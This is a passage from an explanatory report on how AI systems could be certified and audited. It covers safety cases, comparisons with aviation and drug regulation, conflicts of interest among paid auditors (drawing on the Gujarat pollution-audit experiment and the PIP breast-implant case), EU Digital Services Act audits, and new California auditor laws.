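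Bisconti and Galisai want technical standards to separate what software can monitor continuously, what needs periodic structured tests, and what needs a formal reassessment. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages. The supplier could give a new version to one customer for a month, check a large sample of its results by hand, and keep the old version ready. Staged release limits how many people a bad update can harm, but a failure that occurs once in a million uses would probably still appear only after the full release.

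### Safety cases

A *safety case*, also called an assurance case, is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. This is useful when a system changes, because an assessor can see which claims the update affects.

| Claim about the ranking system | Evidence | Assumption | What would reopen the claim |
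|---|---|---|---|
| The CV reader passes on the whole application | Checks on 3,000 CVs | New CVs use similar layouts | A new file format or a new customer's template |
| The model ranks well-qualified people highly | Blind judgements by two recruiters | The jobs are similar to those in the test | Retraining, or use for a new occupation |
| Women and men with similar experience get similar scores | Matched applications and real interview rates | The instructions and cut-off stay the same | A new instruction, or a change in the cut-off |
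| Recruiters correct serious errors | Records of overrides | Recruiters open some low-scoring applications | A heavier workload, or an end to random checks |

If the supplier replaces the CV reader with one that produces text in the same format, it may need to recheck only the first claim. If the new reader also summarises each CV, all four claims are in doubt, because the model and the recruiters now receive different information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this distinction for machines controlled partly by AI, and proposes updating safety cases as evidence arrives from real use. It also points out that a change in the data can undermine the measurements behind a safety threshold even if the change is not dangerous in itself. For example, the ranking system might work well for a new group of applicants, but the old accuracy figure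 is little evidence of that until someone checks whether it holds for them.

The principles for updating a safety case are still undeveloped. A supplier can also easily write a persuasive argument for a product it wants to sell, and the document may leave out a hazard even if every claim in it is true. The best protection is an outside critic. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, for example, it identified a conclusion that the company's evidence didn't adequately support. METR would have had much less to criticise without a written argument.

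### Do aviation and medicine show that it can work?

Defenders of certification can reply that regulators already approve things they don't fully understand. Nobody can predict exactly how a drug will affect a particular patient, but regulators still approve drugs for certain conditions and doses after trials. They then collect reports of side effects and can restrict or withdraw a drug later. Aircraft have limits on weight, speed and weather, and investigators study accidents to make the whole fleet safer. Certification in these fields means that the risk is acceptable within stated limits and that people keep monitoring for problems.

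Bisconti and Galisai propose that a repeated test should produce stable measurements rather than identical outputs, which is a good answer to the complaint that outputs vary. The supplier could score the same 1,000 applications 20 times, report that agreement with recruiters stayed between 86% and 88%, and count how many applicants crossed the cut-off between runs. A certifier could set a limit for both. The missing specification is also less of an obstacle, because a certifier can require a measured result, as a drug trial does, without a rule for every input.

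Even a narrow system takes real work to assess in this way. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a full self-assessment of a program that recognises emotions in faces, based on a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The program's predictions were often uncertain, which the basic accuracy figures had not shown. The original data also lacked the information needed to check fairness, so the researchers had to find another dataset, and they ended up rebuilding the program completely. A company that can't modify an old product would have had to stop at that point. This is one case, and the researchers assessed their own work, but it suggests that a structured assessment can find faults that an accuracy score hides.

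The comparison with aviation is weaker for rare disasters. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead build the aircraft from separate parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent sensors each fail on one flight in 10,000, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million. A second copy of the ranking model gives no such protection, because it will misjudge the same CV for the same reason. Even two different models may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. AI developers therefore have no comparable way to use a few thousand tests to support a claim about one use in a billion.

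Limiting use is also much harder with a general-purpose model. The supplier can restrict the ranking system to certain occupations and languages, and refuse customers who want it for something else. A chatbot's provider can't know whether the next user wants a recipe, a diagnosis or help with an attack. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use is trained to make that decision and sees the patient again. Many people who get a wrong voting deadline from a chatbot, however, will never report the error, and some won't discover it.

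A provider that runs a model on its own computers has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because it can correct a fault for every customer within hours, or switch the model off. It can't do this with a model whose weights people have downloaded, so an approval that relies on later correction shouldn't cover such a model on the same terms.

For now, the aviation and medical approach seems to work well for particular products built on general-purpose models, but only for narrow claims about the models themselves. A certifier could reasonably approve an assistant that answers applicants' questions from the employer's published job descriptions and passes everything else to a recruiter. For the underlying model, it could certify that ten experts with 200 hours to attack a named version, with named safeguards switched on, failed to get instructions for a particular weapon. That finding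 would lapse if the provider changed the version or the safeguards. A certificate that simply called the model safe would cover uses nobody has tested.

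## Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

The company under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the bill, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. In a field experiment on factory pollution in India, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports by about 80%. No AI audit law described so far makes all those changes. California's two new laws will register auditors and ban some conflicts of interest, but the client will still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

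### How a fee can change a finding

Suppose an audit firm charges the employer in the running example $20,000 a year for its New York City bias audit and hopes to keep the client for five years. Using only the employer's data, the firm calculates an impact ratio of 0.79 for women, just below the four-fifths threshold. The employer could give the next four audits, worth $80,000, to a rival that pools data from several employers and reports 0.85. The city's rules let the first firm pool data too, so it doesn't have to lie to keep the client.

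Auditors also have reasons to be honest. One caught writing false reports may lose its reputation or its licence, or be held liable in court. But concern for reputation only deters false reports if outsiders can tell which reports are honest, and readers of an AI audit rarely see the data behind it. Some clients may even prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

Price competition makes this worse. If a client only wants a document to show its customers, it will choose the cheapest auditor, often the one that does the least work.

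### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The auditors visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator. Until the reform, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, mostly textile plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

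- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

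Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some of its plants, without telling the auditors this might happen. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were. A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble and looks more believable than a very clean one.

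Under the new system, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants assigned to them under the new one. This is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement, rather than a better group of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, independent measurements showed that pollution at plants in the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, or 28% lower, according to the summary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

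The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still gain from being lenient. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

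The old system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Nearly a third of the reports were still false, so qualifications and rotation seem to do little when the client chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the audit to check it.

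Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The circumstances were unusually favourable. 3ie points out that the regulator took part in the study from the start, and that industry and auditors already agreed that the old system didn't work.

### What carries over to AI

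The researchers warn in their paper that the results may not apply to other sectors, but in their summary they call it reasonable to expect similar results elsewhere if the reforms are adapted. The more optimistic view seems right for routine bias audits. New York City could collect a fixed fee from each employer, assign an auditor at random, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. If an auditor falsified ten audits, there would then be an 89% chance that at least one would be rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). The second auditor should take the scores directly from the hiring software, because a file edited by the employer would mislead both auditors.

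But more honest audits might not change employers' behaviour. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution, and its regulator had cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, whereas New York City sets no limit on the gap an audit can find between men and women. Better auditors also wouldn't do anything about employers that publish no audit. In Gujarat, the new system didn't persuade more factories to submit audits. About 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year, though some weren't obliged to.

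Random assignment would be hard to use for the most capable AI models. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and any of them could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. Few organisations can examine a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they specialise in different risks. Two of them might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a bonus for matching the second auditor could reward agreement rather than accuracy.

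Paying auditors centrally and rechecking some of their work is more practical. A second auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised and that the scores are right. Fully repeating one audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimated price for an AAL-1 audit. The developers covered by Illinois's audit law could easily afford that.

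### The breast implants that passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It closed in 2010 after investigators discovered that it had been passing off cheap industrial silicone as medical gel, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). The implants had a CE marking backed by TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that was PIP's notified body. The EU AI Act also has notified bodies.

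TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP could therefore pass its inspections by presenting a good process on paper. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation, because it covers how an organisation manages AI rather than the AI systems themselves.

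A French lower court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it of liability in 2015. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a separate case, brought by a German patient, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

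France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, threw out the 2015 ruling in 2018. A court in Aix-en-Provence then found TÜV Rheinland liable in February 2021 and ordered it to pay each plaintiff €3,000. The case involved more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The judges said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

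Other appeals courts reached very different decisions that year, and the Court of Cassation ruled on four of the cases in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). In 2024 it held that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). Its criminal chamber had also recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. These rulings are compatible because TÜV Rheinland could have been both careless and deceived by PIP.

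An inspector could have compared purchases with production quickly and without knowing any chemistry. If 100,000 implants each need 300 grams of gel, the factory needs 30 tonnes, and an inspector who finds receipts for only five would have reason to ask why. The AAL-3 check compares a developer's computing power with its disclosed projects in the same way. An auditor of the ranking system could also copy the model from a customer's computers, in case the supplier has prepared a better-behaved version for the audit.

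The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017. Notified bodies now have to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of some products. The AI Act requires periodic audits when a notified body is involved but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest test so far of compulsory audits that cover machine-learning systems. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, many of which concern the software that recommends videos, selects adverts or removes posts. The first reports came out in late 2024.

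The platform chooses its auditor. Large accounting firms did most of the early work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist in AI audits. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

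For each duty, the auditor must reach, with reasonable assurance, a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". This is difficult because the Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children but doesn't define those words. Auditors often used the platform's own definitions and internal targets instead. EY's first reports generally treated an error rate above 5% as material. Such a threshold is normal in accounting, but it could allow 50,000 errors on a platform that handles a million complaints.

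Many platforms received a negative overall opinion in the first round, though failing a single duty is enough to get one. These opinions show that auditors will criticise clients that pay them, at least when a duty is specific and the law requires a conclusion on it. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about some of the most disputed questions.

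A platform has one month to respond to its auditor's recommendations, and it can reject them if it explains why. The Commission can also investigate platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers. The platforms partly fund the Commission's supervision through a yearly fee, but they can't replace the Commission with another supervisor.

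Researchers anticipated some of these problems. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors could come to depend too much on a few very large clients. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann worried in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would replace ambitious research methods with standard procedures that are easier to sell. The first reports partly support that worry. For the broadest duties, such as assessing risks to society, auditors found it easier to confirm that a platform had followed a process than to judge whether its recommendations were harming people.

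### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who audit AI systems. Neither law requires anyone to have an AI system audited, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "new audit requirements".

The first law creates the status of *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one. Applicants must disclose their methods and benchmarks. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

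Legislators removed the most ambitious parts of the bill. An early version would have protected certified developers from liability when their AI hurt someone, and a later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a liability case. The change is sensible because a developer that could buy legal protection with a certificate would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

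As late as July, the bill also provided for a commission of seven to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry. The final version has no commission, so this law won't produce the state's own standards for judging AI systems. When the agency writes its criteria for judging auditors, it will draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

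The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law.

A firm hired to check whether the employer's controls meet California's privacy regulations would have to register. A firm that only calculates impact ratios for New York City's law probably wouldn't, and neither would a laboratory that runs a benchmark for a buyer. The law is less clear about internal auditors. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, but its ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency can issue regulations and should settle this before 2029.

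To register, an auditor lists the laws it audits against, describes its methods, and explains any claims it makes about their accuracy. It doesn't have to pass an exam. Its reports must list anything in the audit's scope that it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. This disclosure rule would be useful for every AI audit. The auditor must also keep its evidence for ten years.

Auditors can't assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. People who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months can't work on the audit, and no one working on it can negotiate for a job there until it ends. An earlier version of the rules also banned auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor could start discussing a job there as soon as the audit ends.

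Licensed accountants are treated as meeting the law's independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. The state accountancy board investigates their violations. This means a firm doesn't have to follow two sets of rules, but complaints about the same kind of AI audit will go to different authorities depending on whether the auditor is a licensed accountant.

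California's system resembles the one Gujarat had before the experiment, and parts of it are weaker. Gujarat's auditors had to send every report to the regulator, while California's only have to give theirs to the client. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, but it has no duty to repeat any audits. New York City also relied mainly on complaints and received very few. California does protect audit firm employees who report misconduct, and they may be the only people who know that a colleague skipped a test.

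### Proposals from Washington and Virginia

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of a federal law that would go further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, review their audit results and pass possible violations to the Attorney General. Large developers would still hire their own auditors, but they would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents. Virginia has chosen to study independent verification before deciding whether to legislate.

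### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals try to change who can become an auditor, who pays, or what happens after a bad audit.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation or licensing | Keeps out incompetent auditors | A competent auditor may still want to please the client |
| Public overseer | Reviews finished audits and punishes poor work | Needs its own experts and access to confidential files |
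| Pooled funding | Stops the client from threatening to withhold the fee | The client may still control access |
| Insurer funding | The payer loses money if the audit misses a risk | Insurers care mainly about harms that lead to claims |
| Cooling-off periods | Make it harder to reward an auditor with a job | Don't affect the hope of being rehired |
| Liability | Makes careless audits expensive | Victims may wait years, and auditors may avoid risky clients |
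| Government testing | Removes the commercial relationship | Governments may lack staff or face political pressure |

The United States has had a public overseer for financial auditors since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year by reading their files on selected audits. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It often selects risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these firms were experienced and knew they might be inspected, whereas AI auditors have less experience and usually nobody reads their files.

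Congress didn't change who pays financial auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that it also rejected compulsory rotation of audit firms, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported it.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed funding AI evaluators publicly or through a pool, and letting them publish concerns about how a developer behaved during a review. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue, and its managers would choose the evaluators. Pooled funding would remove evaluators' fear of losing a fee, but it would not guarantee them access. METR takes no fee for its reviews of Anthropic and still needs the company's permission to see anything, so a fund for frontier audits should come with a legal right of access.

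Insurers have paid for safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers that wanted fewer building fires. An insurer that covered an employer against discrimination claims would similarly want an accurate bias audit. But most rejected applicants never learn enough to make a claim, so the insurer would have little reason to care whether they were treated fairly. The damage from a catastrophe caused by AI could exceed what any insurer could pay.

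Government testing is most useful where a mistake could be disastrous or the evidence is secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests. Under his plan, qualified third parties would still do much of the testing. Anthropic could afford such a system more easily than a small competitor could, but that doesn't weaken the argument for giving a public authority the final say.

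Random rechecks should probably come first. They work however auditors are paid, and California's auditors will already have to keep the necessary records. Legislators could then add central payment and random assignment of auditors for bias audits and other routine checks that many firms can do.

### Too many rules and too few auditors

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they would set up a state system for AI audits while national and international standards were still developing. It warned of more fragmented rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such rules would burden the supplier of the ranking system, especially if it is small, because it might need different evidence for California, New York City and the EU.

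California's legislators partly answered the objection. SB 813 requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar rules. Much of the evidence, including test results, version records and the identity of whoever approved a release, would be the same everywhere anyway. A single federal law would be simpler, and OpenAI, which supported both California bills, has asked Congress for one. Waiting for Congress would leave the states, including Illinois, without rules for auditors. Illinois's compulsory audits of the largest developers begin a year before California's registry is due.

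The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked established procedures, professional rules and enough resources. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly complains that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist.

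Auditors may not train until there is demand for their work, but demand alone doesn't ensure good audits. New York City's law created a small market for bias audits within about a year, and Gujarat's created a much larger one for pollution audits. Both produced many poor audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. This is a good argument for regulating auditors before making more audits compulsory.

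Legislators can also begin with narrow factual checks, such as whether a document was signed, which accountants and security auditors already know how to do. The few AI specialists available could then spend their time judging whether a developer's tests were any good.
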